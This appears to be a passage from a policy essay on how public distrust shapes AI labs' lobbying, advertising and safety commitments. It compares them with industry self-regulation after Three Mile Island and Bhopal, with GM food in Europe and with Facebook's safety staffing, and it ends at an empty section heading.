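Hashim expects the election to determine AI policy, though he doesn't think AI decided many votes. He forecasts that early in 2027 Congress will pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, the main House proposal, and that it will require the most powerful models to be tested and approved. The bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. An override would then take 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

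Congress can also pressure labs without passing laws. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, predicts more congressional investigations and tells companies to prepare for questions early in the new Congress. It also advises them to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell regulators. A lab that follows this advice will probably make fewer promises, though the ones it makes will be more honest.

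### When distrust blocks oversight

People who distrust the labs don't all want to regulate them. Some suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to restrain it. After four leading labs endorsed a possible pause in September, Olson (2026) reported in the Axios article *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that distrust of the companies had become the main barrier to oversight. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and the investor Bill Gurley argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading labs could lock in their lead.

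This suspicion has an economic basis, because a fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose complying with a safety law costs every developer $20 million a year. A lab with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it, while a startup with $40 million spends 50%. The large lab might welcome the law even if it did nothing for safety, because the law would remove competitors. Axios made a similar point in July about Altman's proposal for an international body to certify companies, since the largest labs already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification would require.

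Critics also distrust the proposed referees. Many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff or take funding from groups worried about human extinction. Olson reports that sceptics consider METR, an evaluator that Anthropic suggested, too close to the company. Career moves add to the suspicion. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the expert group behind SB 53's approach, joined Anthropic as its head of global affairs in August 2026, more than a year after the group reported. Nothing in that sequence shows that Anthropic influenced the group's advice, but that is unlikely to reassure people who already suspect capture.

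The objection is much stronger against some rules than others. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the startup in the example would escape most of the cost. A licence that every developer needed would burden the startup too. Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and have a reputation for long queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. That answers the fear that rules would ruin the industry, but a few large companies can still dominate a thriving industry.

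In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote of negative views of AI, "I think it is fundamentally a crisis of trust." He added that ordinary people don't trust companies, governments or the technology industry. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Anthropic has called for binding audits of frontier models, but a public that distrusts the company may see even a sincere proposal as a trick.

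This distrust probably doesn't explain the administration's choices. Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in February 2025, long before the labs' joint appeal, so the White House didn't need a fear of regulatory capture to oppose regulation. Trump also wanted economic growth and a lead over China.

The wider public does not seem to share the critics' conclusion either. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 86% wanted independent safety standards, so at least 60% held both views. Most people who distrust the labs evidently see that as a reason to regulate them. The suspicion that regulation is a trap matters mainly because some people who hold it advise the president.

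## Advertising, lobbying and promises as answers to distrust

Public hostility has changed how AI companies spend money on politics and how they treat the neighbours of their data centres. Cases where it changed how they test their models are much harder to find. This is partly because a company can buy advertising, fund a campaign or propose a law without postponing a release, and the public will notice these things sooner than a better safety test.

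### Advertising and policy proposals

In February 2026 Anthropic aired two Super Bowl commercials emphasising that Claude, unlike ChatGPT, would stay ad-free, according to *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*. This promise may reassure people who suspect a chatbot of serving advertisers, but it has nothing to do with dangerous capabilities.

In April, OpenAI tried to address fears about jobs and inequality by publishing policy ideas that included a four-day working week and a public wealth fund, which would initially be funded from AI profits and would pay citizens. Newser's *Anthropic, OpenAI Try to Ease Public Anxiety* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also bought TBPN, a podcast friendly to the technology industry, and put it under its top global affairs executive. That executive deals with governments and the public, so OpenAI probably wanted the podcast for its influence as well as its revenue.

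A wealth fund would do more for somebody who loses a job to AI than any test of a model could. But OpenAI can't create a national fund, and it loses nothing if legislators ignore the idea. If OpenAI lobbied for a bill to tax its own profits, that would be better evidence of commitment.

Anthropic set up an in-house think tank and a team to study AI's effects on jobs and society. It also signed deals with consulting and software firms whose share prices had fallen because investors feared AI would replace them. According to Newser, these deals turned some threatened workers into promoters of AI. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute thought the labs had decided it was best "to place yourself in the driver's seat" by helping to write the rules.

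In mid-2026 the big labs announced a $500 million effort to test wage insurance and other ways of helping workers adapt, Platformer's *Why the tech industry can't keep up with the AI backlash* reported. This is the largest of these sums, and if the labs spend all of it, it will be more than six times what AI super PACs spent on the midterm elections.

Some publicity may make the distrust worse. In April, Roon, a pseudonymous writer widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, accused the labs of "burning huge amounts of the commons on public trust in ai" to score minor points against each other (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*). The post blamed lobbyists, publicity and lawsuits. The argument is that a lab that attacks a competitor keeps any customers it wins, while all the labs share the resulting loss of trust in AI, so each attacks more than is good for the industry.

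### Campaign money for and against regulation

Political spending is easier to trace because American law requires campaign committees to disclose it. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the biggest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with around $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that the network planned to spend $125 million that year.

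Leading the Future's main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. An affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, a quarter of it in ten days. Its organisers attributed the surge to a backlash against Leading the Future's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026, citing risks from the misuse of AI and from models that escape human control (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July and said the group could use neither donation to influence elections (Anthropic, 2026). This restriction may matter less than it seems, because the group can spend Anthropic's money on educational work and ask other donors to pay for campaigns.

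*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primary elections. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, who co-authored New York's RAISE Act. Leading the Future opposed him, and Public First supported him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The networks' spending then slowed. By late October they had spent only $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), and contested general-election races had received just 5% of their direct spending. Stan gives a higher final total of $79 million for AI super PACs across 68 seats, probably because that count includes more committees and the last days of the campaign. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive general-election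 race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger over data centres and jobs, and the campaign finance experts he interviewed agreed. Another possible reason is that Leading the Future was saving money, as it received no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Sledge also suggested that backing candidates in safe seats could be a way to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress". But a shortage of money doesn't explain why the network, which was founded to discourage regulation, had evidently become less selective about its allies and spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

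Public opinion therefore probably changed the industry's political tactics. The new tactics could eventually affect safety by leaving legislators freer to pass strict laws, but they don't require any lab to do more safety testing.

Without complete safety budgets from the labs, these sums can't be compared with what the same companies spend on safety. The $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action is about 0.05% of what it raised when it listed its shares in November, which *AISN #86* reported was more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

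### How companies protect their image

A company under attack often has good reason to work on its image before changing its conduct. King said in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* that boycotts rarely do much harm to sales, and that even people who believed they had joined one bought no less than people who hadn't supported it. If the main damage is to the company's image, it can repair some of that damage without changing the practice people object to.

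The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the classic explanation of decoupling in 1977. Organisations need the approval of governments, customers and professional bodies to get money and staff, so they adopt the policies and departments these groups expect. If following a policy closely would disrupt the work, managers keep it on paper and let the work continue as before. They also avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between policy and practice. A school, for example, may check its teachers' certificates carefully but rarely observe their lessons.

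In 2012 Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell described another form of decoupling, in which an organisation follows its policy faithfully but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. AI labs provide possible examples of both forms. OpenAI promised computing power to its Superalignment team and reportedly never delivered most of it. Anthropic ran the biology tests that its policy required, but couldn't tell from the results whether its models were dangerous. An auditor who checked only whether a lab had followed its policy would miss the second problem.

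In its December 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute urged every company to move beyond "high-level existential-safety statements" and produce concrete safeguards. It found that even the best performers lacked the independent oversight that such powerful systems need.

The best evidence on how companies respond to attacks on their image comes from McDonnell and King's *Keeping up Appearances* (2013). They examined 221 activist boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005. For each boycott, they counted the press releases in which the company advertised its good deeds, such as disaster relief or support for the arts, in the six months before and after the boycott was announced. They then matched each company with one that faced no boycott but had a similar size, reputation and number of earlier claims of this kind.

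| Average number of claims per company | Six months before | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Boycotted companies | 2.42 | 3.37 |
| Matched companies | 2.61 | about 2.41 |

The boycotted companies' claims rose by 39%, while the matched companies' fell slightly. After allowing for how many other press releases each company issued, the main statistical model implies that a boycott raised the rate of such claims by about 58%, or roughly one extra press release in half a year.

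Companies made more claims when the threat was more public. Each additional newspaper article about a boycott increased the rate of claims by 12%. Companies in the top third of *Fortune* magazine's reputation ranking had a rate 30% higher than those in the middle third. But highly regarded companies that had already advertised many good deeds reacted less, perhaps because they thought their reputation would protect them.

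None of the press releases mentioned the boycott. A company accused of harming dolphins, for example, could announce a donation to schools without conceding anything about dolphins. McDonnell and King interpret the releases as an attempt to dilute bad publicity rather than answer it.

The extra claims weren't necessarily empty. The average donation announced in a press release didn't change significantly, so companies that issued more releases may have given more money in total. McDonnell and King also didn't measure whether the companies changed the practices that had provoked the boycotts, and King's other research found that about a quarter of prominent boycotts won a concession. But the study does show that we should expect a criticised company to make more announcements whether or not it is reforming, so a lab's extra safety posts after a scandal are almost no evidence of safer practice.

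### Paying for the neighbours' electricity

Companies that build data centres have had to offer more than announcements. Platformer reports that they are offering to pay for increases in local electricity rates and covering the cost of the infrastructure their buildings need. They may not follow through, and the offers do nothing about noise or lost tax revenue, but residents can check their electricity bills to see whether the companies kept their word.

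The pressure behind these offers was strong. In a May 2026 Gallup survey that Platformer cites, 71% of Americans opposed a data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. Nolan reports that local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion between April and June 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, local resistance blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth $130 billion, and the number of organised opposition groups doubled to 833.

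A company would rather pay because delaying a project this large costs more than covering households' extra bills. The 75 projects were worth an average of $1.7 billion each. If money costs a company 10% a year, delaying one of them by a year costs it about $170 million. Paying an extra $5 a month for each of 100,000 households would cost $6 million a year, so $170 million would cover those payments for about 28 years. The interest rate and the number of households are assumptions, but paying would still cost less than the delay even if the bills were several times higher.

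Public opinion changed the companies' conduct here because residents could stop them from building, whereas companies don't need residents' permission to train a model. Higher electricity bills are also easy to see and compensate for, unlike a small chance of catastrophe. Paying those bills helps a company expand faster, while delaying a model for further tests slows it down. Even a company that cared equally about both complaints would find the one about bills much easier to resolve.

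The export controls that led Anthropic to take Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026 were the closest thing to a government refusing to permit a model. Anthropic thought the flaw that prompted them was minor, and outside security experts also disputed the government's concerns. Anthropic still added stricter safeguards and accepted that an older model would handle some routine coding and debugging for Fable's users. According to Platformer, the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions within weeks, after Anthropic had "agreed to proactively detect and address security risks".

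This suggests that labs will change their safeguards quickly when somebody can keep a model off the market, even if the changes leave customers somewhat worse off. But public opinion had no visible influence on the controls. People who distrust a model have no power comparable to the local planning rules that residents can use against a data centre they distrust.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic has the most to gain from a reputation for safety and has faced the most direct accusation of using safety as a brand. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". Over 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks.

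The announcement accompanying the statement, Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), contrasted Anthropic's image with its "reckless attempt" to build AI that can improve itself. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, summarised three charges against Anthropic: that it warns self-improving AI is dangerous while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, that it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

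The statement's signatories believe that Anthropic's rivals are running the same race, but they single out Anthropic because, they argue, only it portrays itself as a safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political gain. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute had made a similar criticism in February, saying Anthropic was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used in its marketing. She also thought its policies had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm that chatbots already cause.

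Anthropic argues in its defence that a commercially successful lab can make its rivals safer. A spokesperson quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said that the company wanted "to make safety something on which AI companies compete" and that it remained true to its vision. Anthropic can also point out that it had a safety team before it had a product, and that its prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A company interested only in its image might have chosen gentler wording, although there are also legal reasons to disclose risks.

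The charge about the pause is the best supported, because anybody can compare the old policy with the new one. The charge about lobbying is harder to judge. Anthropic's $40 million went to a group that supports stronger safeguards than Leading the Future does, which suggests the company doesn't simply oppose regulation. But a company can support regulation in general and still try to weaken particular bills. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, so people with opposite complaints could all endorse the phrase "self-serving regulation". Their agreement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but they may not agree on what the company should do differently.

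The two sides are also using different standards. Anthropic received the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, a C+. It can be more careful than its competitors and still not be safe. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true even of the most careful lab if it were also the most likely to build a dangerous system first.

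Anthropic's reputation for safety would be most useful to the public if the company gave something up to protect it. In November, the statement and a protest by more than 100 people outside Anthropic's headquarters did not stop the largest share sale on record.

### When promises made for image can bind

Even if a company makes a promise only to look good, it may later find the promise hard to break. Staff who joined because of the promise can object or leave, journalists can compare it with what the company did, and a court may treat it as a claim that misled customers or investors.

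Brockman backing out of a second donation is a good example of how staff and journalists can hold a company to its public image. The super PAC Leading the Future had expected him and his wife to give $25 million in 2025 and another $25 million in early 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the first donation, saying the company's leaders were trying to block regulation. In June Brockman told staff that he had no plans to give more and felt terrible that the super PAC had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had announced that no outside political group spoke for it.

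Brockman's message is fairly strong evidence that the staff influenced him, because it was private and unflattering to him. But he had already let the expected date for the second donation pass, so he may have had other doubts too. Hashim and Irwin write that press coverage reportedly fuelled the staff's anger. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. The donation Brockman withheld was up to 125 times as large.

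Courts can enforce a company's claims about itself if the claims are definite enough. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power is a specific figure, so the states suing the company can cite it and ask for records of how much the team received. American courts usually dismiss vague boasts as "puffery", talk that no reasonable person would rely on. An investor who sued Anthropic for not being "safety-first" would therefore probably do worse than one who could show that the company had falsely claimed to have run a particular test.

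Labs can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic likewise rewrote its policy before any situation arose that would have required it to pause. Critics could accuse it of retreating, but not of secretly training a model that its own rules prohibited.

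A public promise is therefore much more useful for getting a lab to be honest about what it has done than for controlling what it does next. To control future conduct, the promise would need to be hard to amend, for example because a contract lets an outsider veto changes. Few labs would grant a veto just to improve their image, since it could one day block a release.

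## When loss of trust made older technologies safer, and when it did not

American nuclear plants became much safer after the public turned against them, and public anger was probably part of the reason. Safety improved less in three other industries that lost public trust. Chemical companies that joined a safety programme probably had fewer accidents, but they didn't cut pollution faster than their competitors. European supermarkets removed genetically modified food without making it any safer. Facebook hired thousands of safety staff and later dropped some of the work.

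### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The damage stayed inside the plant, but the public reaction was severe. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, blamed that reaction for halting the American nuclear industry's expansion for more than three decades. Rising construction costs had already put utilities off new reactors before the accident, so public opinion doesn't fully explain the halt.

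The accident hurt utilities that had nothing to do with it. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, cite research showing that electric utilities' shares fell as a group. They also quote an industry leader who concluded that "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". The quotation comes from Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of the aftermath.

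Within a year, the utilities had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which a panel appointed by President Carter had recommended, according to Claims Journal (2010). Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* reported that INPO had an annual budget of $11 million and would inspect every member's plants each year.

INPO's inspection teams include experienced staff borrowed from other utilities. They compare a plant's performance with standards that the industry helped to develop, and INPO gives the plant a numerical grade. The report is confidential, but the utility's chief executive hears the results. If a plant doesn't improve, INPO can take the matter to the company's board. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington research centre, the possible results include changes of leadership and even a shutdown, and the grade affects the utility's insurance premiums.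 James Ellis, a former head of INPO, also attributes its success to working on nuclear safety "and nothing else".

INPO gained some of this authority only after some members challenged it during its first five years and senior executives responded by making it stronger. It could also call on the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

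Nuclear plants' measured performance improved greatly. The NRC counted about 530 unplanned reactor shutdowns in 1985 and just over a tenth as many in 2007. With roughly a hundred reactors running, the rate fell from about five shutdowns per reactor each year to about one every two years. Workers' exposure to radiation fell to about a sixth of its 1985 level.

It is hard to tell how much of this INPO caused. The NRC's figures start six years after the accident, and every American plant belonged to INPO, so there are no non-member plants to compare. Federal rules also became stricter. *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime* (Rust and Rothwell, 1995) treats the accident as the start of a sudden and permanent increase in safety regulation. State regulators also became more likely to stop utilities from recovering operating costs from customers. In 1988 the NRC began requiring plants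 to assess systematically what could go wrong and how likely it was, and a study covered by UCLA Anderson Review found that these assessments made plants safer.

Utilities also had a financial reason to prevent shutdowns. A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If each sells for $30, an idle day costs $720,000 in lost sales. A utility that cared only about profit would have wanted to avoid most of the faults that INPO's inspectors looked for.

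These rival explanations weaken the case for self-regulation more than the case for public distrust. The stricter federal rules were partly a response to the same public reaction, so distrust may have made plants safer through the government as well as through INPO. The accident also exposed faults that engineers had reason to fix however the public felt. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* lists problems with equipment, procedures, training and attitudes to safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Why NRC Nuclear Safety Inspections are Necessary* argues that, even with INPO, the industry's own assessments should not replace NRC inspections.

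### Chemicals after Bhopal

On December 3, 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. It was the deadliest industrial accident on record. King and Lenox report that the share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the share with an unfavourable view rose from 40% to 58%. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

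The chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989. Its stated purpose was to improve members' performance "in response to public concerns", so this is an unusually clear case of distrust leading to a safety policy. Jennifer Nash found that in other industries too, trade associations impose environmental codes when the public and government consider the industry untrustworthy or unsafe.

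Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying how much, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed a self-assessment each year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any member for failing to comply.

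Outsiders found it hard to check anything. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign group, telephoned 192 member plants and asked nine questions about their policies, which the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those, about 19 plants, answered every question.

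### Did Responsible Care reduce harm?

Andrew King and Michael Lenox could test the programme because American law had required factories to report their toxic releases since 1987. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production.

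Companies that were dirtier than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After 1990, the annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but by only about 2 among members. In other models that compared plants or companies with their own past, membership made no statistically significant difference to relative emissions. King and Lenox therefore had good evidence that the programme hadn't sped up members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it had slowed it.

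The whole industry's emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so loss of trust may still have reduced pollution outside the programme. Lenox credited the clean-up mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

A simple comparison can mislead because companies choose whether to join. If the companies that find it hardest to cut pollution are the most likely to join, the programme will look worse than it is. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods used the fact that a company joins on behalf of all its plants. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade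 the company to join, but it wouldn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana emits. The company's reasons for joining therefore distort the programme's measured effect less at the Louisiana plant.

Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of that decline. The method fails if a company's plants share technology for cutting pollution, because pressure in New Jersey could then affect plants in Louisiana. But even if the true effect was zero, the programme did not do what its pollution code promised.

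The results for accidents are better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69%. A different method gave only 0.66 per 100 plants. The larger estimate also needs caution because members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 against 1.12 per 100 plants a year. The 69% fall is relative to the number of accidents the model predicts members would have had without the programme. In the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the larger estimate is statistically significant only by a loose standard.

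They explain the difference between accidents and pollution by what each costs the company. Accidents lead to lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and managers can prevent many of them fairly cheaply by paying more attention to safety. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and much of the pollution was legal, so companies saved little by reducing it. If this is right, the programme helped companies act in their own interest but did little where safety or cleanliness cost them money.

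### Adding outside inspectors

Critics had said for years that Responsible Care needed independent checks. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994) identified weaknesses that arise when every company benefits from the industry's good reputation but must pay for its own improvements. The association approved compulsory outside certification in 2002, and members had to start obtaining it in 2005.

Certification seems to have made no difference to emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li and colleagues studied 1,460 plants over almost the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. They suggest that plants already had good reasons to follow the safety rules.

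Another likely reason is that the certifiers checked management practices rather than results. A company could have every required procedure and pass its audit while releasing as much toxic waste as before, which is a form of decoupling. INPO's inspectors, by contrast, graded each plant's performance, and a bad grade cost its owner money.

### The danger of repairing a shared reputation

Economists use the word "commons" for a resource that many people share and any one of them can ruin, such as a fishery. Barnett and King argue that companies can share a reputation in the same way. When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, an accident at one makes them suspicious of all. In one study they cite, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors' shares fell further than the recalling company's.

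A shared reputation gives companies a reason to police each other, but it also tempts each of them to leave that work to the others. Barnett and King measured the strength of this shared reputation in the chemical industry by calculating how far other companies' share prices moved from their expected levels in the five days after each of 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. Between Bhopal and the start of the Responsible Care programme, it cost them 1.1%. After the programme began, the loss was negligible.

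The programme reduced the damage from accidents at its members' plants, and non-members benefited as much as members did. Barnett and King think better communication was the reason. Members gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. One city manager who had toured an Exxon chemical plant said he no longer had his earlier fears, although he still expected accidents.

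Responsible Care therefore repaired the industry's reputation without making its members cut pollution any faster. It also largely removed the companies' best reason to police each other, which was fear of one another's accidents. Investors may instead have calmed down for unrelated reasons. Barnett and King tested whether memories of Bhopal had faded and found no evidence that they had.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

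European consumers forced a much bigger commercial change than American chemical customers did, but the change was in what shops sold. In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling a cheap, clearly labelled purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes, and it sold well. By the end of 1999, Britain's main supermarkets had removed GM ingredients from their own-brand food.

Part of the reason was a food scare unrelated to GM crops. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, after officials had said for years that beef was safe. Later that year, American soya arrived in Europe with GM and ordinary beans mixed together, so shoppers could not tell which products contained GM soya. Official reassurances about GM food then carried little weight.

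Supermarkets could drop GM ingredients easily because ordinary soya and maize were available at a slightly higher price, and GM crops mostly benefited farmers rather than shoppers. The European Union went further. It approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, and its later rules required a label on food with more than 0.9% GM content. Since 2015, member countries have been able to ban the cultivation of GM crops that the EU has approved, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory.

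Public distrust didn't make GM food safer to eat. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were riskier than other foods, so there was no known harm to reduce. The stricter approval rules might have caught a dangerous crop if anyone had developed one. But the main effect of distrust was to reduce the use of GM ingredients, especially where shoppers could see them. European farmers still feed their animals large amounts of imported GM soya, and the resulting meat, milk and eggs don't need a GM label.

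### Facebook's safety staff

Facebook is the closest of the four cases to an AI lab, and its parent company, Meta, now runs one. Facebook lost trust after Russian accounts used the platform to influence the 2016 American election. It lost more in March 2018, when newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users.

Facebook's response was expensive and went well beyond publicity. The company had about 10,000 people working on safety and security in late 2017 and about 30,000 by the end of 2018, roughly half of whom reviewed posts. In 2021 it said it had 40,000 and had spent $13 billion on this work since 2016. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, warned investors in November 2017 that the work would significantly reduce profits. The following July, the company forecast slower growth and higher costs, and its shares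 fell by 19% in a day.

It is much less clear whether users became safer. Facebook began publishing regular figures on how much harmful content it removed and how often users saw such content, but the company wrote the definitions and did the counting itself. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers had used to see which posts were spreading.

Meta later scaled back this work. It cut more than 20,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, including some on its safety teams. In January 2025 Zuckerberg announced that the company would stop using independent fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users. He also relaxed the rules on several political subjects and admitted that Meta's filters would "catch less bad stuff". By Meta's own figures, violent and graphic content rose from at most 0.07% of views to about 0.09% in the first three months of 2025. The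 purpose of the change was to remove fewer posts by mistake, and Meta reported that it had roughly halved the number of these removals in the United States.

Distrust contributed to the retreat as well as to the hiring. Many Republicans believed the fact-checkers were biased against them. Zuckerberg announced the change two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, saying the fact-checkers had "destroyed more trust than they've created". A safety programme that a company adopts to satisfy angry critics can lose its purpose when different critics gain power.

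At the time, Meta kept using fact-checkers outside the United States. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover if it fails to manage risks such as disinformation. The threat of fines may have helped keep fact-checking in place there, though Meta also kept it in countries with no such law.

### What separates the cases

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | GM food | Facebook |
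|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did one company's failure hurt the others? | Yes, badly | Yes, mainly from 1985 to 1989 | Yes | Only partly |
| Could anybody punish poor safety? | INPO, insurers and the NRC | Not within the programme | Regulators and retailers | Few in the US, the EU from 2023 |
| Could outsiders measure results? | Yes | Yes, for pollution and serious accidents | No known harm to measure | Barely |
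| Did the pressure last? | Yes | It faded after 1989 | Yes | It changed direction |
| Did harm fall? | Yes, for disputed reasons | Accidents probably, pollution no faster than elsewhere | No known harm to reduce | Unclear |

Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, because nuclear power had all of them. But the chemical industry shows that some are not enough without the others. Its companies shared a reputation, and outsiders could measure their pollution, yet members of the industry's Responsible Care programme did not clean up faster than non-members. This was probably because nobody in the programme punished them for failing. Adding inspectors in 2005 didn't help either, because they checked procedures rather than emissions.

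Offshore oil drilling provides better evidence that outside enforcement matters. The Deepwater Horizon commission found that between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places, so differences between companies are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The commission attributed it to differences in safety culture and regulation.

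The commission also criticised the American Petroleum Institute for writing the industry's safety standards while lobbying against stricter regulation. Oil executives told the commission that the institute's standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", meaning rules that almost every company could already meet. INPO avoided this conflict because it did not lobby.

Andrew King reached a similar conclusion from his later research. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, he writes that effective programmes use outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members. He adds that they also need impartial checks and a way to change the rules as problems emerge.

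Pressure lasts longest when an industry continually needs approval from regulators or customers. Nuclear plants need a federal licence to run, and airlines need passengers. In the 1950s only a fifth of Americans were willing to fly, which gave Boeing a strong reason to make flying safer. By 1991 the number of major accidents each year had fallen by about three-quarters, although airlines were making at least ten times as many flights. Facebook needed no licence and little trust, because users stayed for their friends and advertisers stayed to reach those users.

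### Where the comparison with AI labs fails

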